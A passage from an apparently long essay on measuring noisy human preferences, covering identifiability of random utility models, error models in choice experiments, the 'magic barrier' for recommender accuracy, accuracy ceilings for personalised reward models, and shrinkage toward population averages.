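Reducing the error takes fewer extra answers than detecting a smaller difference. In the first row, going from 5% to 1% error doubles the number of answers needed, to about 130. Halving the difference instead, so that the possibilities are 0.55 and 0.45, quadruples the number needed at 5% error, to about 270.

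*Tight Bounds* also proves that the Chernoff information is at least −½ ln(1 − distance²). The rows of the table exactly equal this minimum, so any other pair of models 0.2 apart can be told apart at least as fast in the long run as 0.6 and 0.4.

### Choosing questions on which the models disagree

Asking better questions can reduce the number of answers we need far more than using better statistics can. In the earlier example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 75.0% of the time, and the Thurstone model predicts 75.3%. Even if we knew exactly how often A beats B and B beats C, we would need about 220,000 answers about A and C to choose between the models with 5% error.

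Now suppose the options are further apart, so that A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 99.5%. These predictions still differ by less than one percentage point, but C beats A more than twice as often under the Bradley–Terry model. About 1,800 answers are enough to tell the two models apart.

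The saving depends on people answering carefully. If they click the wrong option once in a hundred times, these mistakes alone add about one percentage point to C's share, which is more than the gap between the models.

Questions for which two models give the same answer probabilities don't help tell them apart. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, and two preference types differ on only one of them, with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Asking that question three times distinguishes the types as well as repeating the whole questionnaire three times, which takes 30 answers.

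When answers contain no noise, we can sometimes say exactly which questions are necessary. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, considers a planner who wants to learn one fact about a person's ranking and nothing else. Suppose there are five films, and Ann can also watch nothing. To learn which films she would rather watch than nothing, the planner needs five questions, each offering one film or nothing. One menu with all six options is enough to learn her favourite film, if there is any she would watch. But any set of menus that reveals her best two acceptable films also reveals something else about her ranking.

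The planner can use Kumar's result to choose which questions to ask and the Chernoff calculation to estimate how often to repeat them. Suppose Ann's answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.9. If the planner asks each of the five film-or-nothing questions three times, the majority answer is right on all five only 87% of the time. Asking each question five times raises this to 96%, but requires 25 answers instead of the five needed to ask each question once.

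### Two populations that no menu separates

Peter Fishburn published an example in 1998 in which no choice of menu helps. As Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, presents it, there are four options and two possible populations:

- In one, half the people rank the options a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c.
- In the other, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d.

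Everyone always follows their ranking, and everyone in both populations ranks a and b above c and d. There are 11 menus of two or more options. If a menu contains both a and b, half of each population picks a and half picks b. If it contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. The only remaining menu is c and d, which splits each population equally. The choice shares are therefore the same in both populations for every menu, although the populations have no rankings in common.

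The populations differ in which tastes go together. People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population, but prefer d to c in the second. Asking one person both questions is enough to identify the population.

It takes more data if people make mistakes. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently. A person's two answers then fit the first population's pattern with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, if that population is the true one, and 32% if it isn't. We would need to ask 19 people both questions to reduce the chance of choosing the wrong population to 5%.

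The difference matters to a cinema planning double bills. In the first population, showing a with c and b with d lets everyone see their preferred film from each pair. In the second, the same double bills give everyone one preferred film and one they like less.

Turansick also shows that choice shares fail to determine the population exactly when it includes two rankings that have the same top group of options but order both that group and the rest differently. Equal numbers of people with each ranking can then swap their orderings of the rest without changing the choice shares from any menu. With three options this can't happen, because either the top group or the rest contains only one option. With four or more, it always happens if every possible ranking has some supporters. The transport example with suburban commuters is another case.

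Several economists have studied data that record which answers occur together. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2024) analyse joint choices, including one person's choices across different goods or periods, in *Correlated choice*. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) shows how to use people's answers about two hypothetical scenarios to tell whether those willing to pay most in one are also willing to pay most in the other.

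Alternatively, we can assume more about preferences. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, considers choices between gambles. If everyone follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the average utility of its prizes, choice shares determine the whole distribution of preferences. The proof compares one gamble with many slightly altered versions of it. Each comparison shows how a different weighted sum of the utilities varies across people, and together the comparisons determine how the utilities vary jointly.

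Lin proves that this still works if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointment. For *weighted expected utility*, in which each prize has its own weight as well as its own utility, it works with three prizes but fails with four or more. The number of parameters therefore isn't a good guide to whether a model is identifiable. An earlier paper, *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), points out that joint choices from a few menus are enough if preferences are suitably restricted.

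### Three accounts of error

Once we use several answers from one person, we have to say how mistakes enter each of them. Economists and psychologists have used three main accounts:

- **Constant slips.** A person has a fixed preference and picks the other option with the same probability on every question.
- **Noise added to utility.** A person makes more mistakes when the options are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
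- **Varying preferences.** A person's preferences change from one occasion to the next, and each choice follows the preferences of the moment without error. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed this account for choices under risk.

How we account for noise can determine whether we reject a theory of preference. Suppose Ben picks $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45 on 88% of occasions. We then divide both chances of winning by four, so he chooses between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Under expected utility theory, this divides the difference in expected utility by four but doesn't change which gamble is better.

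With constant slips, Ben should still pick the $30 gamble 88% of the time. The same is true with varying preferences, because any set of preferences that obeys expected utility theory ranks both pairs the same way. But with logistic noise added to utility, a choice rate of 88% implies a utility difference of 2, which now falls to 0.5, so he should pick the $30 gamble only 62% of the time. If we observed a fall from 88% to 62%, we would reject expected utility theory if we assumed constant slips or varying preferences, but keep it if we assumed logistic noise. We would reject it under all three assumptions if he picked the $30 gamble well under 50% of the time.

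This may help explain why the rivals to expected utility theory lost their advantage in Buschena and Zilberman's data once the models allowed the noise to vary between choices.

In 1994, two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* compared theories of choice under risk using different accounts of error. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people slip at a constant rate and combined evidence across studies. Earlier tests had usually counted only the answers that fitted each theory, but their method also used the pattern in the answers that didn't. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, added noise to utility and fitted the theories to each person separately. They asked people 100 questions on two occasions and concluded that, for many people, several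 rival theories had not been shown to be better than expected utility theory.

That conclusion might reflect a shortage of data as much as the merits of the theory. Harrison and Rutström (2009) report in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* that Orme and Hey fitted 11 theories to each of 80 people, using 200 answers per person. If two theories differ by only a few percentage points on most questions, 200 answers can't separate them reliably. Harrison and Rutström instead combined two theories in one model and estimated the weight of each from the data.

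### Estimating slips from reversals

Repeated answers make it possible to measure slips without assuming that every question has the same slip rate. In the *true-and-error model* that Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, defends, a person has a true preference that stays the same throughout a block of questions, and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Each question can have its own *e*, as long as it is below ½. If the researcher asks a question twice in a block, the person contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is wrong:

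reversal rate = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If people reverse 18% of their answers, *e* is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Birnbaum's example is a choice between an equal chance of $95 or $12 and an equal chance of $84 or $10. The first gamble is better in every respect, yet some people pick the second. Under the varying-preferences account without slips, nobody should pick the second, so enough data would refute any theory in which people prefer more money to less. If the reversal rate is 18%, the true-and-error model predicts that people will pick the worse gamble by mistake 10% of the time, so seeing them do so at that rate is not evidence against the theory.

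Let *p* be the share of people who truly prefer option S to option R. The probability of picking S both times is then

*p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²,

because a person either prefers S and answers correctly twice, or prefers R and makes two mistakes. Birnbaum applied this to an experiment in which 327 people answered ten questions about gambles twice. On one question, 181 people picked the safe gamble both times, 75 picked the risky one both times, and 71 switched. If each person's two answers had been unrelated, about 146 would have switched. The model's estimates are that 72% truly preferred the safe gamble and that the error rate was 12%. It passed Birnbaum's test on all ten questions, while the assumption of unrelated answers failed on all ten.

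The model that treats a person's answers as unrelated fails, as expected, but this only shows that different people have different preferences. The true-and-error model's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. When each person answers one question twice, the model can fail only if switching is more common in one direction than the other. Any population in which each person has a fixed probability of choosing each option, and answers independently each time, will therefore pass the test.

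For example, suppose half of people truly prefer A, half truly prefer B, and everyone makes mistakes 10% of the time. In another population, 32% always pick A, 32% always pick B, and 36% toss a coin each time. Both populations split 50–50 overall and have a reversal rate of 18%, so two answers per person can't separate them. Four answers per person can, because 29.5% of people in the first population would split their answers three to one and 4.9% would split them two to two, compared with 18% and 13.5% in the second. About 75 people would then be enough to distinguish the populations with 5% error.

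The 327-person experiment provides direct evidence that some people were more error-prone than others. Birnbaum separated the 183 people who contradicted themselves on at most one of the ten questions from the other 144. The estimated error rates were 0–4% in the first group and 9–32% in the second. Grouping people by how often they contradicted themselves exaggerates this difference, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

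### The dispute over transitivity

The true-and-error model became part of a dispute over whether people's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that some people's preferences between gambles formed cycles. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed his data, ran a new experiment and concluded that the evidence was compatible with transitive preferences.

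They used a varying-preferences model, in which a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. The model implies the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If Ann's ranking puts A above B on 80% of occasions and B above C on 70%, it must do both on at least 50%, and on those occasions it also puts A above C.

Birnbaum objects that choice shares can satisfy this inequality even if a person is never transitive. Suppose Ann spends a third of her time with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. She picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Ben follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A two-thirds of the time, and the reverse cycle the rest of the time. His choice shares are the same as Ann's, and both satisfy the inequality. As in Fishburn's example, the two differ in which answers occur together.

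Whether we can see that difference depends on how often people's preferences change. Birnbaum assumes that people keep the same preferences throughout a block of questions. If Ben does, his three answers in each block will form a circle, apart from slips. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test treats every answer as an independent draw, as if Ben's preferences might change between one question and the next. His answers within a block would then be unrelated, and looking at them together would tell us nothing beyond the choice shares.

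Both sides looked for evidence in the same experiment, in which 18 people each made 800 choices. They saw every pair of gambles within each of three sets of five 20 times, with other questions in between to disrupt their memory. Birnbaum compared each person's answers across different rounds of one set. For 15 of the 18, answers agreed less the further apart the rounds were. A result like this would occur about 0.4% of the time if answers were independent and preferences stable. He also cites another study in which a few people perfectly followed one ranking for several rounds and later the opposite ranking.

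In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) applied a different test to all three sets. For each person and each pair of gambles, they counted how often consecutive answers differed and compared this with the number expected if answers were independent. About 3% of the 540 tests showed a significant discrepancy, no more than chance would produce. They also argue that further tests Birnbaum proposed in 2012 have unknown false-positive rates, and that people who failed them on one set of gambles often passed on another.

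These findings are less contradictory than they look, because 20 answers about one pair are too few to reveal a modest drift. Suppose a person chooses one option with probability 0.8 in the first ten answers and 0.6 in the last ten. The expected number of switches between consecutive answers is 7.6, compared with 8.0 for a constant probability of 0.7. The standard error is about two switches, so Cha and colleagues' test would almost never detect the drift. Birnbaum's comparison is more sensitive to this kind of change because it pools all ten pairs in a set and tests for a trend over time.

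However, drift alone doesn't undermine Regenwetter and colleagues' conclusion. Cha and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality holds even if preferences change over time, as long as they are transitive at every moment. They also note that several published true-and-error models themselves assume independent answers. Birnbaum accepts that his model implies independence when a person has only one true set of preferences, but not when the person switches between several.

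The two sides mainly dispute which data could have revealed circular preferences if they had been common, and Birnbaum's case on this seems stronger. They hardly disagree about transitivity itself. Birnbaum estimates that only about 1% of people in the 327-person experiment had truly circular preferences among the three gambles he analysed. Of the 183 more consistent people, 77% showed the same transitive ranking.

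His own model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that true preferences don't change within a block. Birnbaum and Quan, in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions, and found the analysis robust to certain violations. The simulations don't measure how often real people change their minds within a block.

### Identifying types of behaviour

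People may differ in how they choose as well as in what they like. Some users of a film service might consider every film on the page, while others always click the first one. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) ask when the share of people picking each option from a single menu is enough to determine how common each type of chooser is. They assume the researcher knows only which options each type could pick.

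Their condition is that we can assign each type a different option that it could pick. Suppose one type always picks A, another picks A or C, and a third might pick any option. The condition holds because we can assign A to the first, C to the second and B to the third. It fails if two types can only pick A, or if there are more types than options.

When the condition holds and the types' choice probabilities are known, only one set of type shares fits the data, for almost any values of those probabilities. But a service that doesn't know the probabilities can still be unable to determine the shares. Suppose some users always pick A, the rest pick B with some unknown probability, and 30% of all choices are B. The second type could be 30% of users and always pick B, or 60% of users and pick B half the time. Both explanations satisfy the condition.

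Kops and colleagues use Kruskal's theorem about three sets of answers to show that observing several choices by the same people can reveal both the type shares and the choice probabilities. In this example, even two choices per person would help. If the second type always picks B, 30% of users will pick it twice, compared with only 15% if that type picks B half the time, independently on each choice.

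## How accurate can predictions of noisy ratings be?

Even a service that had identified every user's latent preferences would sometimes predict their answers wrongly, because each new answer contains fresh noise. The *accuracy ceiling* is the best score any predictor can reach on such answers. If a service's developers know roughly where the ceiling is, they can judge whether the remaining errors are worth working on.

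### The magic barrier

Suppose Ann's latent value for a film is *v*, a system predicts *f*, and she then gives the rating *v* + noise. The squared error is

(*f* − *v* − noise)² = (*f* − *v*)² − 2(*f* − *v*) × noise + noise².

The noise averages zero and is unrelated to the prediction, so the middle term averages zero too. That leaves

expected squared error = (*f* − *v*)² + noise variance.

If we average this over users and films and take the square root, we find that the root-mean-square error (RMSE) can't fall below the square root of the average noise variance. This limit is called the *magic barrier*. Said and Bellogín define it as the RMSE of a system that knows every user's expected rating of every film.

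The square of a system's RMSE is the square of its own error plus the square of the noise. If the barrier is 0.5 stars and a system has an RMSE of 0.85, its predictions are typically √(0.85² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.69 stars away from the latent values, which is more than the 0.35-star difference between the RMSE and the barrier.

The best prediction also depends on how we score it. For the person who gives a film four stars six times out of ten and three stars the other four times, predicting 3.6 gives the lowest RMSE, 0.49. But predicting four stars gives a lower average absolute error, 0.4 compared with 0.48 for 3.6. As *The Magic Barrier Revisited* points out, absolute error favours the median rating rather than the mean.

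We can estimate the barrier from repeated ratings. In Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver's study, it is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. This is smaller than the typical difference between a person's two ratings of the same item, because that difference contains noise from both. A person's earlier rating therefore predicts their next one less accurately than their latent value would, and a good enough system could be more accurate than the earlier rating.

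*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies how people judge the authenticity of images, takes a similar rule for correlations from classical test theory. If two sets of noisy scores have a correlation of *r* with each other, each has a correlation of √*r* with the latent values.

Estimating the barrier takes much less data per person than measuring one person's noise. Jasberg and Sizov say it takes several hundred ratings of the same item to measure someone's uncertainty about it with acceptable precision. The barrier is an average, so two ratings for each of 1,000 user-film pairs would estimate it with a standard error of about 2%, if the noise is normally distributed and has the same variance for every pair.

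Said and Bellogín regard any improvement below the estimated barrier as meaningless, because the system may be fitting noise. No system's expected error on new ratings can be below the true barrier, so an error well below the estimate suggests that test ratings have leaked into the training data or that the estimate is too high. Their estimate is more likely to be too low, because their formula gives half the true noise variance on average. For a true barrier of 0.7, it would give about 0.5.

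They also look for a way to predict each user's barrier without repeated ratings. They measure how consistently a user rates films that share a feature such as genre, and find that this consistency correlates with the user's barrier. Recommendation errors were also smaller for more consistent users. But someone whose ratings of comedies vary widely may have stable tastes that genres don't describe, so a larger error doesn't necessarily mean more noise.

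### How close are film recommenders to the barrier?

*The Magic Barrier Revisited* calculates a barrier of about 0.733 stars from repeated ratings of trailers, using only the 213 of 335 user–trailer pairs whose ratings varied. Counting the other pairs as having no noise lowers the barrier to about 0.58. The paper also divides each sum of squares by five instead of four, which makes the variances 20% too small on average. Correcting that as well raises the barrier from 0.58 to about 0.65.

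Jasberg and Sizov then applied their results to the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. They gave each of the 2.8 million test ratings a random noise variance, drawn from the distribution in their experiment, and calculated an RMSE barrier of 0.6687. The winning system had an RMSE of 0.8567, so they concluded that there was room to improve by about 20%.

The same two corrections would lower the Netflix barrier to about 0.60. Noise would then account for about half of the winner's squared error, instead of 61%. But the main uncertainty is whether the 67 people who rated trailers were about as consistent as Netflix subscribers rating films.

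The test behind their conclusion also contains an error. They give the barrier's standard deviation as 0.0007 but later treat that number as its variance. As a result, they require the winner to be at least 0.1587 above the barrier, only slightly less than the actual gap of 0.1880. With a standard deviation of 0.0007, the requirement would be 0.0042. This smaller requirement must be closer to correct, because their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0004 for this many ratings. Their conclusion that the winner had not reached the estimated barrier is therefore much safer than their test suggests.

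*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's predictions of their own ratings with those of recommenders. MovieLens had asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. These members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained.

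Chen and colleagues also combined all the machine predictions in one model. Adding the member's guess to this model reduced its mean squared error from 0.921 to 0.685, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.122 to 0.363. So about a quarter of the combined model's error was not noise. This conclusion doesn't require repeated ratings, because the guess could not have improved a system that had already reached the barrier. The result implies that the barrier for these ratings is at most about 0.83 stars (√0.685), sampling error aside.

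Chen and colleagues did have repeated ratings for another 1,444 combinations of member and film, with a median gap of three years. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so predictions equal to the latent values would have a correlation of about 0.93 with new ratings. If noise also made up 14% of the variance in the 551 ratings, the barrier for those ratings would be about 0.44 stars. This estimate is rough, because the samples differ and some tastes probably changed over three years, but it suggests that response noise accounted for less than half of the error in even the best forecasts.

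A recommender may be unable to avoid some errors that repeated ratings don't count as noise. Suppose Ann sees a film on a miserable evening and dislikes it from then on. If she rates it twice without watching it again, both ratings will be low, so the effect of that evening won't count as noise. But no system could have predicted that effect beforehand. Predictions made before someone watches a film may therefore be unable to get error as low as the barrier estimated from repeated ratings.

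### The ceiling for comparisons

When Ann chooses between two options, the best prediction is the option she picks more often. Let *q* be the probability that she picks it, so *q* is at least ½. The prediction is right with probability *q*, and two independent answers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

The accuracy ceiling *c* is the average of *q* over people and questions, while the retest agreement *a* is the average of *q*² + (1 − *q*)². They satisfy

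*a* ≤ *c* ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2.

The lower limit holds because 1 − *q* is never larger than *q*, so *q*² + (1 − *q*)² is at most *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *q*.

To find the upper limit, we rewrite the probability of agreement as ½ + 2(*q* − ½)². The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so *a* ≥ ½ + 2(*c* − ½)². Solving for *c* gives the limit.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same chatbot reply both times in 68% of comparisons. If we treat this as agreement between two-option answers, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. Both extremes are possible:

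- If people pick their usual choice 80% of the time in every comparison, they agree with themselves 68% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%.
- If people always give the same answer in 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 64%, they also agree with themselves 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%). The ceiling is then 68%.

We can't tell which case we are in from two answers per comparison, because they let us estimate the average of (*q* − ½)² but not the average of *q*. A third answer doesn't help if both options are equally popular, because people would give the same answer three times in 52% of comparisons in either case. With four answers, all four would match in 41% of comparisons in the first case and 44% in the second, and we would need about 1,200 comparisons for that gap to be twice its standard error.

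When people repeat answers from memory, the true ceiling can be lower than both limits. In the earlier example, everyone leans 60–40 towards A and half of them repeat their first answer from memory, so retest agreement is 76%. The formula then puts the ceiling between 76% and 86%, but nobody could correctly predict these people's first answers more than 60% of the time.

### Do good systems become indistinguishable?

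*The Magic Barrier Revisited* also argues that recommenders become indistinguishable as they approach the barrier, because their ranking could change whenever users re-rated the same films. Jasberg and Sizov report in their companion paper that the probability of ranking two systems wrongly was often 33% or more.

The calculation treats the two systems' scores as independent. But we normally test both systems on the same ratings, so they face the same noise. If Ann gives a film an unusually low rating, that usually worsens both systems' scores.

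Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 stars. One system predicts every latent value exactly, and another is always off by 0.1 stars, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Their expected mean squared errors are 0.49 and 0.50. With 10,000 normally distributed ratings, each score has a standard error of about 0.007. If the scores were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the expected difference itself, and the worse system would have the lower measured error about 16% of the time.

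Now compare the systems rating by rating. When the second system is off by *d*, the difference between their squared errors is

(noise − *d*)² − noise² = *d*² − 2*d* × noise.

The squared noise has cancelled out. The remainder has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.14, so the average over 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.0014. The same difference of 0.01 is now about seven standard errors, so the worse system would almost never score better.

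| Number of ratings | Difference in standard errors, unpaired | Difference in standard errors, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 2.8 million | 17 | 120 |

The first row uses the number of user–trailer pairs that went into the 0.733 estimate. With so few ratings, Jasberg and Sizov would have struggled to tell these systems apart even with a paired test.

Their claim is partly right, because scores do move closer together near the barrier. With the same noise, halving a system's own error from 0.4 to 0.2 stars reduces its RMSE from 0.81 to 0.73, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the RMSE only from 0.707 to 0.702. Smaller errors also take more data to detect. To get a paired difference of two standard errors between a perfect system and one that is off by 0.1 stars, we would need about 800 ratings, or about 78,000 if it is off by 0.01. With enough ratings,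 different systems can be distinguished at any level of quality, though at some point the difference will be too small for users to care about.

Real comparisons need more ratings than this, because ratings by the same user are not independent and systems make errors of varying size. Chen and colleagues scored every forecast on the same ratings and calculated margins of error by resampling whole members. The members' guesses about the order in which a member would rank films were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders. However, only 77 members had given films different enough ratings to be included, and the difference could be due to chance.

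Other details of a comparison can matter as much as noise. When Chen and colleagues withheld members' latest ratings from one trained recommender, the correlation between its predictions and the later ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.42. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) found that two mathematically equivalent ways of fitting a model could give different results on whether items were tied, even though their predictions differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴. A further check therefore counted tiny differences as ties.

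### Predicting answers and recovering preferences

A system can score poorly against noisy ratings and still predict people's latent preferences well. In the example with noise of 0.7 stars, the worse system's RMSE is 0.707, but its predictions are only 0.1 stars from the latent values. Someone who saw only the RMSE would think the system's error was about seven times as large as it is.

If we know the noise variance, we can subtract it from the mean squared error to estimate the system's own error, which here is √(0.50 − 0.49) = 0.1. Near the barrier, this estimate is very sensitive to the noise estimate. If we estimated the noise standard deviation as 0.69 instead of 0.70, the system's own error would come out as 0.15. If we estimated it as 0.71, the system's total error would appear to be below the barrier.

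For comparisons, let *s* be the share in which the system correctly identifies the person's usual choice. If people give their usual answer with the same probability *q* every time, and the system's mistakes are unrelated to theirs,

observed accuracy = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*).

The second term covers cases where the system's prediction and the person's answer both differ from the person's usual choice, so the prediction counts as correct by accident. When *q* is 80%, a system that identifies 90% of usual choices matches only 74% of answers.

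Reversing this formula requires knowing how the noise is distributed across comparisons. Suppose a system scores 65% on data with 68% retest agreement. If *q* is 80% everywhere, the system identifies people's usual choice in 75% of comparisons. If people are perfectly consistent in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest, it identifies their preference in 92% of the comparisons where they have one.

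More answers to the test questions would reduce this uncertainty. For example, averaging four independent ratings of the same film halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the system's own error makes up a larger part of its score.

Even when the accuracy ceiling is high and the test data is clean, a system may not get near the ceiling because it has to learn from the limited, noisy answers it has. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) estimated the weights that people gave to different features of jokes, using a median of 70 jokes per person. The reliability of these weights between halves of the data was only 0.26.

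### Ceilings for personalised models

Several recent papers on predicting individual answers report a ceiling on accuracy, but they often use retest agreement as if it were that ceiling. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement for such preferences. By the formula above, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74% to 85%. The 73.9% also comes from only 46 comparisons, so its standard error is at least 6 percentage points.

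The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, so 73.9% is not a limit for every kind of comparison. A service that acts only on confident predictions needs to know the limit for those comparisons, which may be much higher than the average.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) uses language models to predict people's survey answers from their answers to other questions. The predictions scored 71.72% and people's own earlier answers scored 81.72%, so the paper reports that the models reached 87.67% of test–retest accuracy. Guessing inflates this ratio. On yes-or-no questions with 81.72% retest agreement, tossing a coin would score 61% on it. The highest achievable accuracy on such questions could also be as high as 90%.

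High agreement can come from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting each question's average answer. After this subtraction, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.612 across 49 questions in the Twin-2K-500 data. If the noise is independent, about 39% of the variation around the average answers was noise, and even predictions that matched people's latent answers perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.78 with the answers they gave.

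The highest achievable accuracy can differ between predicting a group's choice and predicting its members' choices. *TASTE* (2026) had panels of five people compare AI-generated graphic designs, and reports two ceilings for predicting the majority's choice. One is 74.1%, the average share of raters who sided with the majority. The other is 76.7%, the accuracy of a system that guesses when the panel splits 3–2 and is otherwise always right.

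Neither ceiling is a strict limit. If 60% of all potential raters prefer design A, and a panel splits 3–2, there is a 60% chance that the three prefer A. A system that had learned the overall preference could therefore do better than guessing. The ceilings are also of little use for estimating how well a system can predict one particular rater, who might disagree with the panel but always give the same answer.

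Some benchmarks avoid response noise by constructing the right answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write one reply to meet a user's criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated the two kinds of reply about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on average for meeting the criteria, so a judge who knew the criteria should rarely be wrong, but the best reward model scored 75.94%.

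But in the main test the reward models received no profile of the user, so this score doesn't show how well a personalised model could do. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models beat chance because personal criteria partly overlap with what people generally want. The annotators also found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful, which gave the models another way to tell the replies apart.

Eldagla and colleagues also used noise-free answers for their simulated users, so a system that knew each user's true preferences scored 100%. On real answers, their shared model scored about 63% on PRISM and 70% on Community Alignment. Without repeated answers from the same users, we can't tell how much of the remaining error is noise.

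The estimated accuracy ceiling can depend heavily on the choice of estimator when there are few answers per question. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares estimates for GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that people labelled with emotions. For a model with an error rate of 38.2%, one estimator attributes 39% of the error to unavoidable disagreement between annotators (an accuracy ceiling of about 85%), while another attributes all of it (a ceiling of about 61%). Brain researchers face the same problem with noisy recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that four common estimators each put the ceiling too low in some settings.

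Even a rough ceiling on accuracy can expose a mistake. *TASTE* warns that any accuracy above 78% on its data probably comes from leaked test answers or wrong labels. The bug that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe, the earlier personalisation method, caused a similar leak and raised accuracy from about 59% to about 98%. The software had formatted every rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the rejected reply without learning anything about preferences.

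## When does personalising beat treating users alike?

Most services have only a few noisy answers from each user, far too few to reach the accuracy ceiling. A film service can base its predictions for Ann on her own ratings, on everyone's average, or on a mix of the two.

### The best mix

Suppose users' latent values for a film average 3 stars, with variance *v*, and each rating has response noise with variance *s*. The service knows the average and has *n* independent ratings of the film from each user. If it predicts 3 stars for everyone, its mean squared error in estimating latent values is *v*. If it uses each user's own average rating, the error is *s*/*n*, which is lower than *v* once *n* exceeds *s*/*v*.

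If the service instead gives the user's own average a weight of *w* and the population average a weight of 1 − *w*, the error is

*w*² × *s*/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × *v*.

This is smallest when

*w* = *v*/(*v* + *s*/*n*),

and the error is then 1/(1/*v* + *n*/*s*). Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each user's ratings towards the population average. The table shows the errors when *v* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.5.

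| Ratings per user | Population average | User's own average | Best mix | Weight on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 83% |

If Ann gives the film five stars once, the best estimate of her latent value is 3 + ⅓ × 2, or about 3.7. Her own ratings alone beat the population average only once she has given three, but mixing them with the population average beats it after one. Knowing the population average is equivalent to having *s*/*v* extra ratings from each user, which is two in this example.

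The benefit of personalising looks smaller when we test predictions on new ratings, because those contain fresh noise. Two ratings per user halve the error in the latent values but reduce the RMSE on new ratings by only 9%, from 0.87 to 0.79 stars.

Shrinkage is best on average but not for every user. If latent values follow a normal distribution, the mix of one rating and the population average is less accurate than the population average alone for the 47% of users whose latent values are within about 0.3 stars of it. They lose little, because the population average already suited them. For the 5% who are more than a full star from the average, the mix is less accurate than their own single rating. A user two stars above the average typically gets an estimate only 0.67 stars above it.

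### What if the service gets the weight wrong?

Single ratings reveal only the total variance, *v* + *s*, which is 0.75 here. A service that attributes all of it to preference will take Ann's first rating at face value, for an error of 0.5. A service that attributes all of it to noise will ignore her rating, for an error of 0.25. If *w*\* is the best weight, using a different weight *w* increases the error by

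(*w* − *w*\*)² × (*v* + *s*/*n*).

After one rating, over-personalising is therefore the worse mistake. After ten, ignoring a user's ratings (0.25) is much worse than relying on them entirely (0.05). For any number of ratings, using half the best weight loses a quarter of the benefit of mixing, while using double loses all of it. Designers who don't know the right weight should probably err on the low side.

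The best weight on a single rating, *v*/(*v* + *s*), equals the correlation between users' first and second ratings of the film, so a service can estimate it directly from repeated ratings. With 100 repeated pairs, the standard error is about 0.09. An error of that size loses about 0.006, compared with the 0.083 that mixing gains, so a service can learn the weight from a small sample of users and apply it to everyone.

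Memory is a bigger problem than sampling error. If half of the users repeat their first rating from memory, the correlation comes out at 0.67 instead of 0.33. The service then gives each user twice the best weight, and the whole benefit of personalising disappears.

### Ask again, or ask about something new?

Suppose Ann has rated one horror film, and the service can ask her for one more rating. We can split the variance of 0.25 into 0.15 from differences in how much users like horror in general and 0.10 from users' quirks about individual films. The table shows the error of the best estimate for each film, given her ratings.

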